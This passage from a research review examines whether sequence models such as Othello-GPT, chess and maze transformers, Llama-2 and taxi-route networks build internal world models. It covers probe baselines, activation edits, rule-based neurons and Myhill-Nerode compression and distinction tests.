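For Othello, the ceiling is 100 percent, because the moves determine the board. Garg tried three floors. A decoder given only the square and the move number was right 62 percent of the time, and adding information about the last four moves raised this to 66 percent. For the highest floor, the decoder was given the board as it would be if no disc were ever flipped, including whether anyone had played on each square, which player, and how many moves ago. It was right 80 percent of the time without computing any flips. Garg then probed the released Othello-GPT on 1,000 new random games and compared the results with this last floor.

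| Labels | Probe | Accuracy | Floor without flips | Share of headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 0.74 | 0.80 | −0.30 |
| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Mine, theirs, empty | Linear | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The linear probe for black and white scores below the floor, so its score is no evidence that the network tracks flips. The linear probe with relative labels closes 92 percent of the gap between the floor and a perfect score. Because this floor differs from the true board only in the flips, the network must have computed most of their effects.

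The 45 percent in the middle row probably understates what the network encodes. Garg trained the probes on only about 4,700 positions per square and calls their accuracies lower bounds. The original nonlinear probes were right 98.3 percent of the time, which would put the share at about 91 percent if the test positions were comparable. A stronger floor, such as one that guessed flips from rules of thumb, would lower all of these shares, which is a good reason to choose the floor before looking at the scores.

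The floor is always right about empty squares, because nobody has played there, but it is right about occupied squares only 64 percent of the time. Only the occupied squares leave room for improvement, but nearly half of the squares in the average are empty ones that the floor already gets right.

### Latitude and longitude in language models

The dispute over maps in language models shows that probe scores are much harder to interpret for geography than for Othello, because nobody can list all the rules of geography. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) fed the names of 39,585 places around the world to Meta's Llama-2 models. Linear probes predicted latitude and longitude from the activations at the last token of each name, with an R² of 0.88 for the smallest model and 0.91 for the largest. For places in New York City, R² was only 0.22 to 0.36. The researchers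 called such representations "basic ingredients" of a world model.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted the numbers but rejected the conclusion. The published map put dozens of cities far out in the Atlantic, a mistake no competent person would make, and he argued that correlations between places and what people write about them are no substitute for a map. His co-author Ernest Davis proposed testing the model by asking it for the distance between a misplaced city and a correctly placed one. If the answer does not reflect the misplacement, the model is not using the decoded positions. Davis also complained that the decoded longitude runs in a straight line from −180 to 180 degrees, with no sign that the ends meet.

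The complaint about longitude has the same weakness as the black and white labels in Othello. The researchers had the probe predict longitude as a straight line, so the result doesn't show whether the network represents it as a line or a circle. The cities that the map puts in the Atlantic are ambiguous too, because the error could come from the network's activations or from the probe's translation of them into degrees. Davis's test is better because it would compare the decoded position with what the model does.

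Gurnee and Tegmark had themselves raised a more damaging possibility. A network might encode only which country a place is in, while the probe, which is trained on the true coordinates, learns where each country lies and puts every place at its country's centre. The map would then be in the probe rather than the network. To test this, they trained probes with one country left out and measured, for each place, what fraction of other places the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. Random guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, this error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was left out. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance, which they took as weak evidence for real spatial structure in the network.

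Marcus also objected that the result was not new, since researchers had extracted rough geography from word statistics as early as 2009. Gurnee and Tegmark replied that such studies covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) had found only limited geographic knowledge, but Gurnee and Tegmark discounted this finding because the largest model in that study was tiny compared with theirs.

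Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested the objection on the places Gurnee and Tegmark used. He replaced the activations with static word vectors, fixed lists of numbers that summarize which words occur near which others. No network processes the name, and a name with several words gets the average of their vectors. These vectors predicted coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59. Vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which distinguish places that share a name, reached 0.79. Llama-2-7B reached about 0.9 on the same entries, with a median error of 758 kilometres against 2,448.

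*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) helps explain why word statistics do so well. Under certain conditions on how often words occur together, the main dimensions of the word vectors capture broad variation across space, and later ones add finer detail. A linear probe can then recover approximate coordinates from a few dimensions, but it misses the fine detail.

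Barenholtz's most informative comparison is with a predictor that uses no language model. It is given each place's country and predicts the average position of that country's places. Its R² is 0.96 or more, higher than any of the Llama-2 scores, so a network that encodes only countries could also produce an R² of 0.9. Within countries, the latitudes predicted from Llama-2-7B's activations correlated with the true ones at only 0.35, and the longitudes at 0.23, though these are well above the 0.06 and 0.05 for one set of static vectors. When Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that a linear function of the country could predict, a new probe still ordered places within their countries, with correlations of about 0.55. So the network seems to encode something finer than country membership, though this finer information adds little to the overall R².

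He also left whole continents out of the probe's training data. With every representation he tested, including Llama-2's, the probe then did worse than guessing the average. This is weaker evidence against the representations than it seems, because a probe trained without the Americas has seen few places at their longitudes and must extrapolate. But it shows that high accuracy on randomly chosen places depends on having nearby places in the training data.

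Spelling alone also explains a surprising amount. Garg's decoder saw only short strings of letters from each name and reached an R² of 0.61 for places around the world. The Llama-2 probes closed 70 to 77 percent of the gap between that score and a perfect 1, so they had access to much more than spelling. For places in New York City, spelling alone reached 0.33, with a confidence interval from 0.29 to 0.37. The largest model scored 0.36, which is within that interval, and the smallest scored 0.22, which is below it. Because names in the city often include a borough or a street number, spelling can indicate location, and these scores are not evidence that either model has a map of the city.

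Barenholtz's results undermine the inference from a high R² to a map inside the network. He does not conclude that language models lack world models, and that would not follow, because a network could learn a map from word statistics and then use it. The evidence from these probes fits a coarse model of the world, accurate about countries but vague about places within them, at least as well as it fits a detailed one.

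### What an average can hide

A probe can classify almost every square correctly and still get many boards wrong. If a probe is right on 98.3 percent of squares and its errors are independent, it gets all 64 squares right on only about a third of boards. At 99.6 percent, it does so on about 77 percent. Real errors probably cluster, which would leave more boards entirely correct but put more errors on each of the others.

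An overall accuracy near 99 percent can hide the fact that a probe's errors cluster, as they do in Othello-GPT. Li, Hopkins and colleagues found that probes of moderate size were less accurate just after a square changed state, improved for a while, and got worse again when the state had lasted a long time. Nanda and colleagues found that accuracy also drops towards the end of a game. They could not tell whether the network stops computing the full board because simpler rules are enough by then, or relies on those rules because it fails to compute the board.

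To detect a partial model, researchers need to measure the probe's accuracy separately for each kind of state and history. In Othello, this includes its accuracy on occupied squares, on recently flipped discs and at each stage of the game, along with the share of boards it decodes entirely correctly. The probe also needs enough training examples of each kind of state and history, or gaps in its training data will look like gaps in the network's model.

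A probe may also score low in one region because the input there contains less information. Garg trained small transformers to estimate an overall effect from the results of several studies, and probed them for the total weight of the evidence, which depends on how much the studies truly differ. On data unlike the training data, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the highest R² the input allowed also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the share of the headroom recovered rose from 78 to 82 percent. The new data were less informative, so the drop in raw R² was not evidence that the model's representation had broken down. On the five-cell line or the Othello board, the moves always determine the state, so the ceiling stays at 1 and missing information cannot explain a low score.

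A probe's accuracy, however it is broken down, can't show that the network uses the information the probe reads. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge this. They also set the activation of a single neuron that tracked dates, which changed the decade the model predicted for a famous song, film and book. The evidence that Othello-GPT uses its encoded board comes from experiments that edited the encoding and checked whether the predicted moves changed to match.

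## Whether board-game models use the board they represent

Researchers test whether Othello-GPT uses the board that a probe can decode from its activations by altering that board. They run the network on a list of moves, pause partway through the layers, and change the activations until the probe's output for one disc changes. Then they let the computation finish. The moves in the input still lead to the original board. The predictions should stay the same if the network computes them directly from those moves or from some other part of the activations. If it computes them from the encoded board, they should become the legal moves on the altered board.

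A change in the output after an edit is by itself weak evidence that a model uses the edited feature, because almost any large disturbance changes the output. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe an edit to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in which researchers fixed a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its usual maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model then answered that it was the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz take this as evidence that the model uses the feature, but there is no standard for what a good model of the world should have answered after such an edit. In a board game, researchers can use the rules to list the legal moves on the altered board beforehand, and an edit that merely damaged the network would hardly ever produce exactly that list.

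The strongest test of this kind edits the activations to represent a board that no legal game reaches. If a legal game does reach the altered board, the edit may have pushed the activations into the pattern that goes with another stored game, and the network may be producing the moves that followed in that game. Every edit on the five-cell line is open to this objection, since changing cell 3 to cell 5 could amount to swapping one table entry for another. A board that no legal game reaches has no table entry, so to get the moves right, the network has to compute them from the squares.

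If a model succeeds on boards that no legal game can reach, it can't be relying on stored boards, but it could still be using rules about short lines of squares. Whether a move is legal depends only on the lines of discs running out from its square, and a board made unreachable by changing one disc still consists mostly of lines that occur in ordinary games.

### Edits to the Othello board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues tested 1,000 edits that led to reachable boards and 1,000 that led to unreachable ones, changing a single square each time. They nudged the activations in small steps until their nonlinear probe reported the new board, and repeated this at every layer from a chosen one to the last. Nanda and colleagues needed only an addition at each layer:

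x′ = x + αp

Here x is the list of activations, p is the linear probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on the chosen square, and α sets the size of the push.

Both studies scored the result the same way. If the altered board had N legal moves, they compared these with the network's N most probable moves, and counted the illegal moves the network included plus the legal moves it left out. Each wrong move therefore counts as two errors, so an average of 0.12 errors means at least 94 percent of cases had none. As a baseline, they scored the unedited network's predictions against the altered board.

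| Edit | Study | Errors without edit | Errors with edit | Cases with no error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a square, reachable board | Li, Hopkins and colleagues | 2.68 | 0.12 | at least 94% |
| Change a square, unreachable board | Li, Hopkins and colleagues | 2.59 | 0.06 | at least 97% |
| Flip a disc | Nanda and colleagues | 2.72 | 0.10 | at least 95% |
| Erase a disc | Nanda and colleagues | 2.73 | 0.02 | at least 99% |
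| Edit the board after move 30 | Nanda and colleagues | 1.99 | 0.11 | at least 94% |
| Remove the signal that a disc has just flipped | Nanda and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.49 | at least 75% |

The edits worked at least as well on unreachable boards as on reachable ones, which is hard to explain if the network relies on stored games. The last row concerns another signal that Othello-GPT encodes, which marks the discs the latest move flipped. Removing that signal for one disc usually made the network predict as if the disc had not been flipped.

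Li, Hopkins and colleagues also edited each square of the represented board in turn and measured how much the edit changed the probability of the network's most probable move. In the network trained on random games, the squares with a large effect were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares also mattered, as one would expect if expert moves depend on more of the board.

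### Deleting a chess piece

The error counts above come from a network trained only on random games. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) reports that the same techniques gave poor results on the Othello network trained on human games. Karvonen suspected that this network's training set was too small, and trained chess networks with 8 and 16 layers on 16 million human games. Linear probes classified 99.1 and 99.6 percent of squares correctly, against about 75 percent for untrained networks.

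Each test started from a piece the network was about to move, such as a pawn on c2. Karvonen subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on that square, left the game record unchanged, and sampled five moves. Without the edit, about 41 percent of the moves were legal on a board that lacked the piece, mostly because the network kept moving it. With the edit, 90 percent were legal for the smaller network and 92 percent for the larger one, across 5,000 positions.

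That rise might only mean that the edit discouraged the network from moving the deleted piece, since most of its other moves would have been legal anyway. The results on the original board are more informative. The larger network's share of legal moves there fell from 99.9 to 85.4 percent, because it now moved other pieces into the square that the deleted piece still occupied. The edit may also have damaged the network, causing some moves that were illegal on both boards. But only 8 percent of its moves were illegal on the edited board, so at least 6.6 percent were legal on the edited board and illegal on the original. The unedited network almost never makes such moves, and they make sense only if the network treats the square as empty.

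As a side effect, the edits made the other pawns less distinct in the decoded board. Balogh and Jelasity got a different result with their chess network, finding that it mostly did not use the decoded boards.

### Opening a passage in a maze

Unlike a game board, a maze stays fixed while the network solves it. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on mazes of five by five and six by six cells, placed within a seven-by-seven grid. The input lists the open connections between neighbouring cells, with a semicolon after each, then gives a start and a target. The network has to write out the path between them. They studied two networks, nicknamed Stan and Terry, which solved 96.6 and 94.3 percent of mazes respectively.

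To find the encoded connections, Spies and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder rather than a probe. This second network breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They then looked for features that signalled a particular connection. Terry had one feature for each connection, located at the semicolon that followed it. Stan had two, one specific to the connection and one active for all connections.

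The researchers then switched single features on or off and checked whether the path changed to fit the altered maze. Adding a connection worked better than removing one. In Stan, adding succeeded in 35 percent of cases and removing never did.

Stan's failures with removal have little to do with whether it uses the encoded maze. To test a removal, the researchers had to start from a maze with one more connection than any in Stan's training data. Stan has a separately learned code for each input position, and it failed on inputs of that length even without edits. Yet it could sometimes handle an extra connection that the researchers added directly to its activations. At least part of the failure on long inputs is therefore an access failure, in which the network can use a connection but cannot reliably read it from a longer list.

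### Why an edit can fail

Several of these experiments failed at first, or at some layers, in networks that other edits show to be using the board. When Li, Hopkins and colleagues edited a disc at only one layer, the next layer, which still had access to unedited information from earlier in the computation, restored the disc's original colour. The change lasted only after they repeated the edit at later layers. Nanda and colleagues likewise found that editing too few layers left the predictions largely unchanged.

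An edit can also use the wrong direction. Earlier attempts to edit maze networks with linear probes had failed, and Spies and colleagues attribute this to the two-feature code they found in Stan. Editing along the probe's single direction would have disturbed both the general feature and the specific one.

The effect of an edit also depends on its layer and strength. Karvonen edited the smaller chess network at one layer at a time. After edits at the fifth of eight layers, 85.5 percent of moves were legal on the edited board. The figure was 42.5 percent at the last layer, about the same as with no edit, and 7.7 percent at the first, which was far worse. When Karvonen tried a range of strengths for each position, at least one produced a legal move about 98 percent of the time.

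These problems complicate the best-known case of a network that seems not to use the board it represents. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained Othello networks with one to eight layers. They took two possible next moves from the same position, ran the network on the second, and edited one layer so that the probe's reading matched the board after the first. They then checked whether the network's output resembled its output after the first move. In the eight-layer network, the edits worked best in the middle layers and had no effect in the last two, although the probe there was right on 99.5 percent of squares. A four-layer network with one attention head per layer behaved in much the same way.

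In one-layer networks the edits did not work. The smallest one-layer network still played legal moves about 95 percent of the time, and probes decoded the board about as well as they did from the first layer of the deep network, where they were right on 91 percent of squares. Hazineh and colleagues conclude that shallow networks encode the board without using it. If so, this is the kind of unused representation that a causal definition of a world model is meant to exclude, and a probe alone would not have shown that it was unused.

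This conclusion is a little too strong. Editing the output of a one-layer network can affect only the final conversion into move probabilities, because the rest of the computation is already done. The deep network doesn't respond to edits at that stage either. The experiment therefore shows that the one-layer network doesn't use the board represented at the end of its layer, but it might still use board information within the layer. A failed edit is good evidence that a representation is unused only if the same method works elsewhere in the network and enough of the computation comes after the edit.

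### What a successful edit leaves open

A successful edit shows that the encoded board can control the output, but not how much the output normally depends on it, particularly if the edit makes large changes at every layer and overrides whatever else the network has computed.

Nanda and colleagues found a sign that Othello-GPT does not always compute legal moves from the board. For each position, they looked for the first layer at which the probe got all 64 squares right and the first layer at which the network had all the legal moves right. If the network always computed moves from the board, the board should be right first. From about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes right first, and this happened more often as the game went on. The pattern persisted when the researchers required only 90 percent of the board to be right, or only the squares that made the legal moves legal.

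Late in a game few squares are empty, and each is more likely to be a legal move, so the network may be able to predict moves with simpler rules. But the edits after move 30 still worked. Nanda and colleagues suggest either that the network has several circuits for predicting moves, or that simple rules produce an early guess, which later layers refine using the board. Hazineh and colleagues found that their edits had little effect late in the game, and suspected that the network was relying on surface statistics by then. The two results may differ because Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time. Neither result supports the view that the network uses only the board.

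A second copy of the board would be another complication, because an edit might change only one copy. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, checked for one by deleting the directions that their probe used and training a new probe on what remained. Accuracy fell from 99.4 to 33 percent, no better than random guessing among three labels. So that layer has no second copy that a linear probe can read, though it could have a nonlinear one.

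### The rules that compute the board

The edits don't show how the network works out the board. Othello-GPT can't update the position after every move, as a person would. Nanda and colleagues point out that this would take 60 layers for the longest game, one per move, and the network has eight, so it has to work on the whole list of moves at once.

The model appears to work out the state of the board with many narrow rules. In an example that Singh and colleagues take from the earlier work they extend, one neuron in the network's second layer becomes active when someone has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It then pushes the encoded state of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs", meaning that the discs belong to the player who has just moved.

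This is only a rule of thumb. Suppose B4, C4 and D4 all belong to the other player and E4 is empty. The move to A4 may be legal because it traps discs along a diagonal, but it traps nothing in this row, so the three discs keep their colour. The rule still pushes all three towards the wrong colour, and other parts of the network have to correct the error.

Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically by fitting a decision tree to each neuron, a sequence of at most four yes-or-no questions about the board, the last move and the discs it flipped. In the sixth of the eight layers, the trees explained more than 70 percent of the variation in activity for each of 913 neurons out of 2,048, or about 45 percent. The activity of the other neurons may depend on longer rules or on no rule of this kind.

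The rules capture much of what the well-explained neurons contribute to the network's predictions. When the researchers replaced those neurons in whole layers with the outputs of their trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they instead removed the neurons or fixed them at their average activity, performance dropped sharply, especially in the sixth and seventh layers.

In a finer experiment, Singh and colleagues chose, for each of the 60 playable squares, a pattern of three squares that makes a move there legal, such as a particular diagonal. They switched off the neurons whose trees responded to that pattern. The move's probability then fell by 0.057 on average in positions where the pattern made the move legal, and by 0.031 on average in control positions where a different pattern, such as a row, made it legal.

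In some cases the probability fell much further than the average. When squares near the centre are excluded, because the method worked less well there, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34 percent of the targeted cases and 8 percent of the controls. The neurons therefore do roughly what their rules describe. But in about two thirds of the targeted cases the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so Singh and colleagues infer that the network has other mechanisms that their trees do not capture.

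### Whether many rules amount to a model

Some critics, including Mitchell in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, treat such "bags of heuristics" as evidence against a world model. Quanta Magazine compares the search for a coherent Othello board to looking for a whole elephant and finding "a bit of snake here, a chunk of tree there, and some rope".

The comparison is misleading for Othello-GPT, because probes recover nearly the whole board and edits show that the network uses it. Only the method of computing the board is fragmented. An electronic circuit that adds two numbers in parallel also consists of many small operations, each handling only a few digits, yet it can add. With eight layers, the network has little room for anything more like a step-by-step algorithm.

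The rules in the later layers count even less against a world model. A legal move must trap a line of discs in at least one direction, and a board of 64 squares allows at most six such patterns in any direction, one for each possible number of trapped discs. A complete list of these patterns would be long, but it would specify exactly when each move is legal. These rules also take the board as input. Singh and colleagues' trees predicted the neurons about equally well whether they used the true board or the board encoded in the network.

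*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) defines Othello-GPT's model to include both the activations and the pathways by which they influence the predicted moves. Under this definition, rules that connect the board to the moves are part of the model, not an alternative to it.

The critics' inference would be sound if the network's rules led straight from the moves in the input to the predicted move and never combined into a shared board. Researchers can test for a shared board by changing the encoded state of one square. If the network has one, the change should affect every move that depends on that square and leave the others alone. A network without a shared board has no single place where a small edit would have all these effects. In Othello-GPT, the edit has the expected effects in most positions, including ones that legal play cannot reach.

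If the rules combine to give the right board in every position, they implement a full model, however untidy it looks. If some positions lack the rule needed to correct a faulty rule, the network has a local model with gaps. On the row from A4 to E4, a gap would make the network get the same discs wrong whenever the pattern recurred, whatever happened in the rest of the game. If the network had stored games instead, its mistakes would depend on the game's history.

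The network's illegal predictions can also show which part of its computation is wrong. If it predicts a move that is illegal on the true board but legal on the board a probe decodes, the error probably comes from the rules that compute the board, and correcting the wrong square in the activations should remove the error. If the decoded board is right and the prediction is still illegal, the error comes from the rules that use the board or from a shortcut that bypasses it.

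The errors known so far fit a model with weak spots. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up the probability that Othello-GPT gives to all illegal moves. This total rises over the game and reaches 7.1 percent at move 58, although the network's top prediction is illegal in only 0.01 percent of cases. The rise could come from gaps in the network's rules or from an access failure, since late positions also follow the longest histories.

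Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found that probes on their Othello network were less accurate for squares that had no bearing on the next legal moves, a weakness that does not depend on the length of the game. They traced how training had shaped the encoding and found that the pressure to predict the immediate next move clearly helped only with squares that mattered to that move. The other squares were encoded mainly because a transformer uses the same parameters at every point in the game, so what it learns at points where a square matters also operates at points where it doesn't. Later predictions that draw on earlier activations made a smaller contribution.

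This sharing of parameters is a reason to expect the model to learn more than a separate rule for every case. But it also means that the encoded board is weakest on squares where an error doesn't change which moves are legal now. A next-token test can't detect these errors, and they can affect play only later, when the legal moves depend on those squares.

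## Whether sequence models treat equivalent histories alike

Two histories that lead to the same state should allow the same continuations, and two that lead to different states should eventually allow different ones. Comparing longer continuations can therefore expose errors that a next-token test misses, and it requires only the network's outputs.

### States defined by what can follow

Cells 2 and 3 of the five-cell line allow the same next moves. The shortest sequence that separates them is LL, which is legal only from cell 3. The other two-move sequences (LR, RL and RR) are legal from both.

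In the late 1950s the mathematicians John Myhill and Anil Nerode turned this kind of comparison into a definition of a state. Two histories are equivalent if the same continuations are legal after both. By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a finite automaton can generate a set of legal sequences only if the histories fall into finitely many groups of equivalent ones, and the smallest such automaton has one state per group. Legal walks on the line fall into five groups, one for each cell. Someone who knew only which walks were legal could therefore work out that there are five states and which histories lead to each.

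Vafa, Chen and colleagues apply the idea to networks. They define the *interior* of a pair of states as the sequences that are legal from both. The *boundary* consists of the sequences that are legal from one state but become illegal from the other at the last move. For cells 3 and 2, the shortest boundary sequence is LL, followed by LRLL and RLLL, then longer ones. A test of only the next move misses all of these because even the shortest has two moves.

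The interior can be enormous. In the version of Connect Four where players fill the whole grid, the state is the number of discs in each column. Suppose two boards with 1,000 rows differ only in the first column, which holds 3 discs on one and 4 on the other. The shortest sequence that is legal on only one board drops 997 discs into that column. Columns take so long to fill that a player choosing them at random does well when only the legality of the next move counts. Vafa and colleagues count about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves that fail to distinguish two boards on a much smaller grid, even though four moves can be enough.

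### Compression and distinction

Vafa and colleagues therefore score networks only at the boundary. They take two histories, s₁ and s₂, that lead to states q₁ and q₂. Let B be the true boundary, the sequences that are legal from q₁ and first become illegal from q₂ at their last move. Let B′ be the network's own boundary, defined the same way by what it accepts after s₁ and after s₂. Then

recall = share of B that the network accepts after s₁ and rejects after s₂

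precision = share of B′ that is really legal from q₁ and illegal from q₂

*Distinction* precision and recall are averages over pairs of different states. For *compression*, the two histories lead to the same state, so the true boundary is empty and recall is undefined. Precision is 1 if the network's boundary is also empty and 0 otherwise.

A small program that stores only the last two moves shows how the scores work. After LL it accepts only R, after RR it accepts only L, and otherwise it accepts both. The example compares its behaviour after RR, which ends in cell 3, with its behaviour after RRL, which ends in cell 2. For continuations of up to four moves, the true boundary is LL, LRLL and RLLL.

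- The program accepts LL after RR and rejects it after RRL, which is correct.
- It accepts LRLL after both histories, because it has forgotten where the walk began.
- It rejects RLLL after RR, because it refuses a third R in a row.

Its recall is 1/3. The only sequence in its own boundary is LL, which does separate the two cells, so its precision is 1. RLR and RRL both end in cell 2, but it accepts LL after RLR and rejects LL after RRL, so it fails at compression on this pair.

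A program that always accepts both moves treats all histories alike, so it would score 1 for compression on every pair but 0 for recall. The same is true of the random player in Connect Four. A compression score therefore means little without a distinction score.

### Three networks trained on taxi rides

The street map in the taxi experiment has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way connections between them. A state consists of the taxi's current intersection and its destination, so there are about 21 million states. Vafa and colleagues built three training sets. The first contained 2.9 million shortest paths between real pickup and drop-off points from early 2014. The second contained 31 million "noisy" shortest paths, computed after adding random delays to the streets to imitate traffic, and the third contained 91 million random walks.

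The networks learned their tasks well. On new trips, 97 percent of the routes from the network trained on shortest paths were the shortest possible, and 94 percent of the routes from the network trained on noisy paths were the shortest under one of the traffic patterns in its training data.

| Training data | Legal next turn | Probe for the intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
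|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The three trained networks have the same rounded scores for legal turns, though none was perfect, and their probe scores are similar. Their boundary scores are very different, and all three do badly on compression.

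For the compression test, the researchers picked a state and walked randomly backwards from its intersection to generate two routes of equal length leading to it. They sampled 30 complete continuations from the network after one route, using only turns it gave a probability above 1 percent. A pair passed if the network also gave every turn in the 30 continuations a probability above 1 percent after the other route.

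This procedure is harder on two of the networks than on the third, because random walks resemble only the third network's training data. The researchers discarded routes containing a turn to which the network assigned a very low probability, but the remaining random walks need not be shortest paths. A network with a local model, accurate along shortest paths and useless elsewhere, could therefore score as low as 0.10, and so could a network with no model.

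The compression test can also count correct predictions as errors on the noisy paths. A taxi's detour around one street is evidence about where the delays are, and so about the best way to continue. Even an ideal predictor of those rides would therefore sometimes expect different continuations from the same intersection, depending on the route so far. The test counts this as an error if it pushes the probability of a turn below 1 percent. Random walks don't have this problem, because when the routes are of equal length, how a walk reached an intersection doesn't affect how it continues. The random-walk score of 0.50 is therefore the most informative of the three.

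The random-walk network's distinction scores of 0.99 and 1.00 also call for caution. The researchers drew pairs of states at random from all of Manhattan, so the two intersections are usually far apart. The scores don't show how well the network distinguishes adjacent intersections.

### Why 0.50 is not half a map

The compression score is the share of pairs that pass, and one unlikely turn in 30 long continuations is enough to fail a pair, so a score of 0.50 doesn't mean the map is half right. If each continuation had an independent 2.3 percent chance of containing such a turn, the score would be 0.50. With continuations of 50 turns, that is roughly one such turn in 2,200.

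The failures are probably not independent, at least for the network trained on shortest paths. Its score was 0.14 with 10 sampled continuations, 0.12 with 20 and 0.10 with 30. If the failures were independent, the score would have fallen to about 0.02 with 20 continuations and almost to zero with 30. So this network seems to handle about a tenth of pairs consistently and to fail on most of the others almost immediately. Vafa and colleagues also found that its score was lower at intersections with more two-way streets. These breakdowns would be more useful for the random-walk network, but they don't report them for it.

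Two other results count against the half-map reading. When the researchers compared only the next turn, the random-walk network's compression score was 1.00, so it treats the two routes alike at first. When Beckmann and colleagues kept the routes fixed and changed only the destination, the score was 0.98 for the nearest destinations and 0.17 for the farthest. If half of the intersections were missing from the network's map, it should fail at about half of them even on short trips.

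A network can score high on the compression test without having a map. The test only checks whether two routes lead to the same predictions, and those predictions can be wrong. Beckmann and colleagues measured a score of 0.40 for a barely trained network that kept to real streets on fewer than 2 percent of rides.

The score also depends heavily on the researchers' threshold for accepting a turn. The results below are for the random-walk network and use fewer samples than the main results.

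| Minimum probability of an accepted turn | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01% | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.0001% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

With a very low threshold, the network accepts nearly everything, so it scores well on compression and badly on distinction. No setting gives perfect scores, and Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network looks incoherent at all of them. But a network that scores 0.79 for compression and at least 0.97 for distinction is much closer to the true map than the headline figure of 0.50 suggests. A fixed threshold also turns tiny differences into failures. With a threshold of 1 percent, a pair of routes fails if a turn has a probability of 1.1 percent after one and 0.9 percent after the other, though for most purposes the network treats the two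 routes alike.

One way to avoid the threshold is to compare activations. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) does this for transformers that write out intermediate steps while tracking a state. For each pair of histories, it divides the number of neurons active after both by the number active after at least one. This ratio should be high for histories that lead to the same state and low for others. The study concludes that these transformers recover the automaton, even at the level of neurons. Measuring compression this way would also show whether the network's activations already differ when two histories reach the same state, or whether its predictions only diverge later.

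### The reconstructed map and the detours

The strange map of Manhattan came from another test of the same networks. Vafa and colleagues sampled 6,400 trips and had the network generate a route for each. To draw the map from these routes, their algorithm started with the true intersections and no streets, and added a real street whenever a route used one. When a route took a turn that didn't exist, the algorithm added a made-up street in that direction, ending at the intersection that let the route continue furthest. It could not fit 1,987 of the random-walk network's routes to the map.

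A few mistakes in the routes could make a good map look bad, so the researchers ran a control. They took correct routes and changed one direction at random in a fifth of them, which matched the share of the network's routes that were invalid. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real map than the one reconstructed from the network's routes.

This control rules out isolated slips, but not every other explanation in which the network's map is intact. After a single wrong direction in a correct route, the following turns still fit the true streets, so the algorithm only has to add one short false street. But a network with an intact map may also lose track of its position and continue with turns that suit another part of town. The algorithm then has to add a street to a place where those turns work, and that street can easily be a flyover. Beckmann and colleagues later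 found errors of this kind.

To test whether the incoherence matters in practice, Vafa and colleagues forced the networks to take detours. With random detours at 10 percent of turns, the network trained on shortest paths completed 8 percent of its routes, and the one trained on noisy paths completed 3 percent. With detours at half of turns, neither completed any. The network trained on random walks still completed 97 percent with detours at half of turns and 74 percent with detours at three quarters. When each detour was instead the legal turn to which the network gave the lowest probability, those figures fell to 93 and 51 percent.

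The researchers take the match between these results and the boundary scores as evidence that the scores measure something real. The match holds for their three networks, but those also differ in training data, and two were trained only on sensible taxi routes. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* offers a better comparison because its four networks were trained on the same random walks with different objectives. All four scored 100 percent on the next-token test.

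| Training objective | Compression | Routes completed with 75% random detours |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | 0.65 | 85% |
| Several tokens, predicted separately | 0.64 | 95% |
| Several tokens, predicted jointly | 0.32 | 87% |
| Next token and next internal state | 0.71 | 95% |

The network with by far the lowest compression score handled detours slightly better than the ordinarily trained one. With only four networks, this pattern could be chance, but it is a reason not to treat compression as a measure of how well a network will handle unexpected situations. The first row also shows that ordinary training can produce a score above 0.50. That network made six passes over the data, whereas the original made one.

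### Othello openings and seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues also applied their scores to the two original Othello networks. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression, 0.99 for distinction precision and 1.00 for distinction recall. These scores agree with the evidence from probes and edits that it has a nearly complete model of the board. It also produced legal games in at least 96 percent of trials, however often the researchers replaced its moves with other legal ones.

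The network trained on championship games scored 0.00 for compression, the same as an untrained network. It completed 66 percent of games legally when 1 percent of moves were replaced, and 5 percent of games when 10 percent of moves were replaced.

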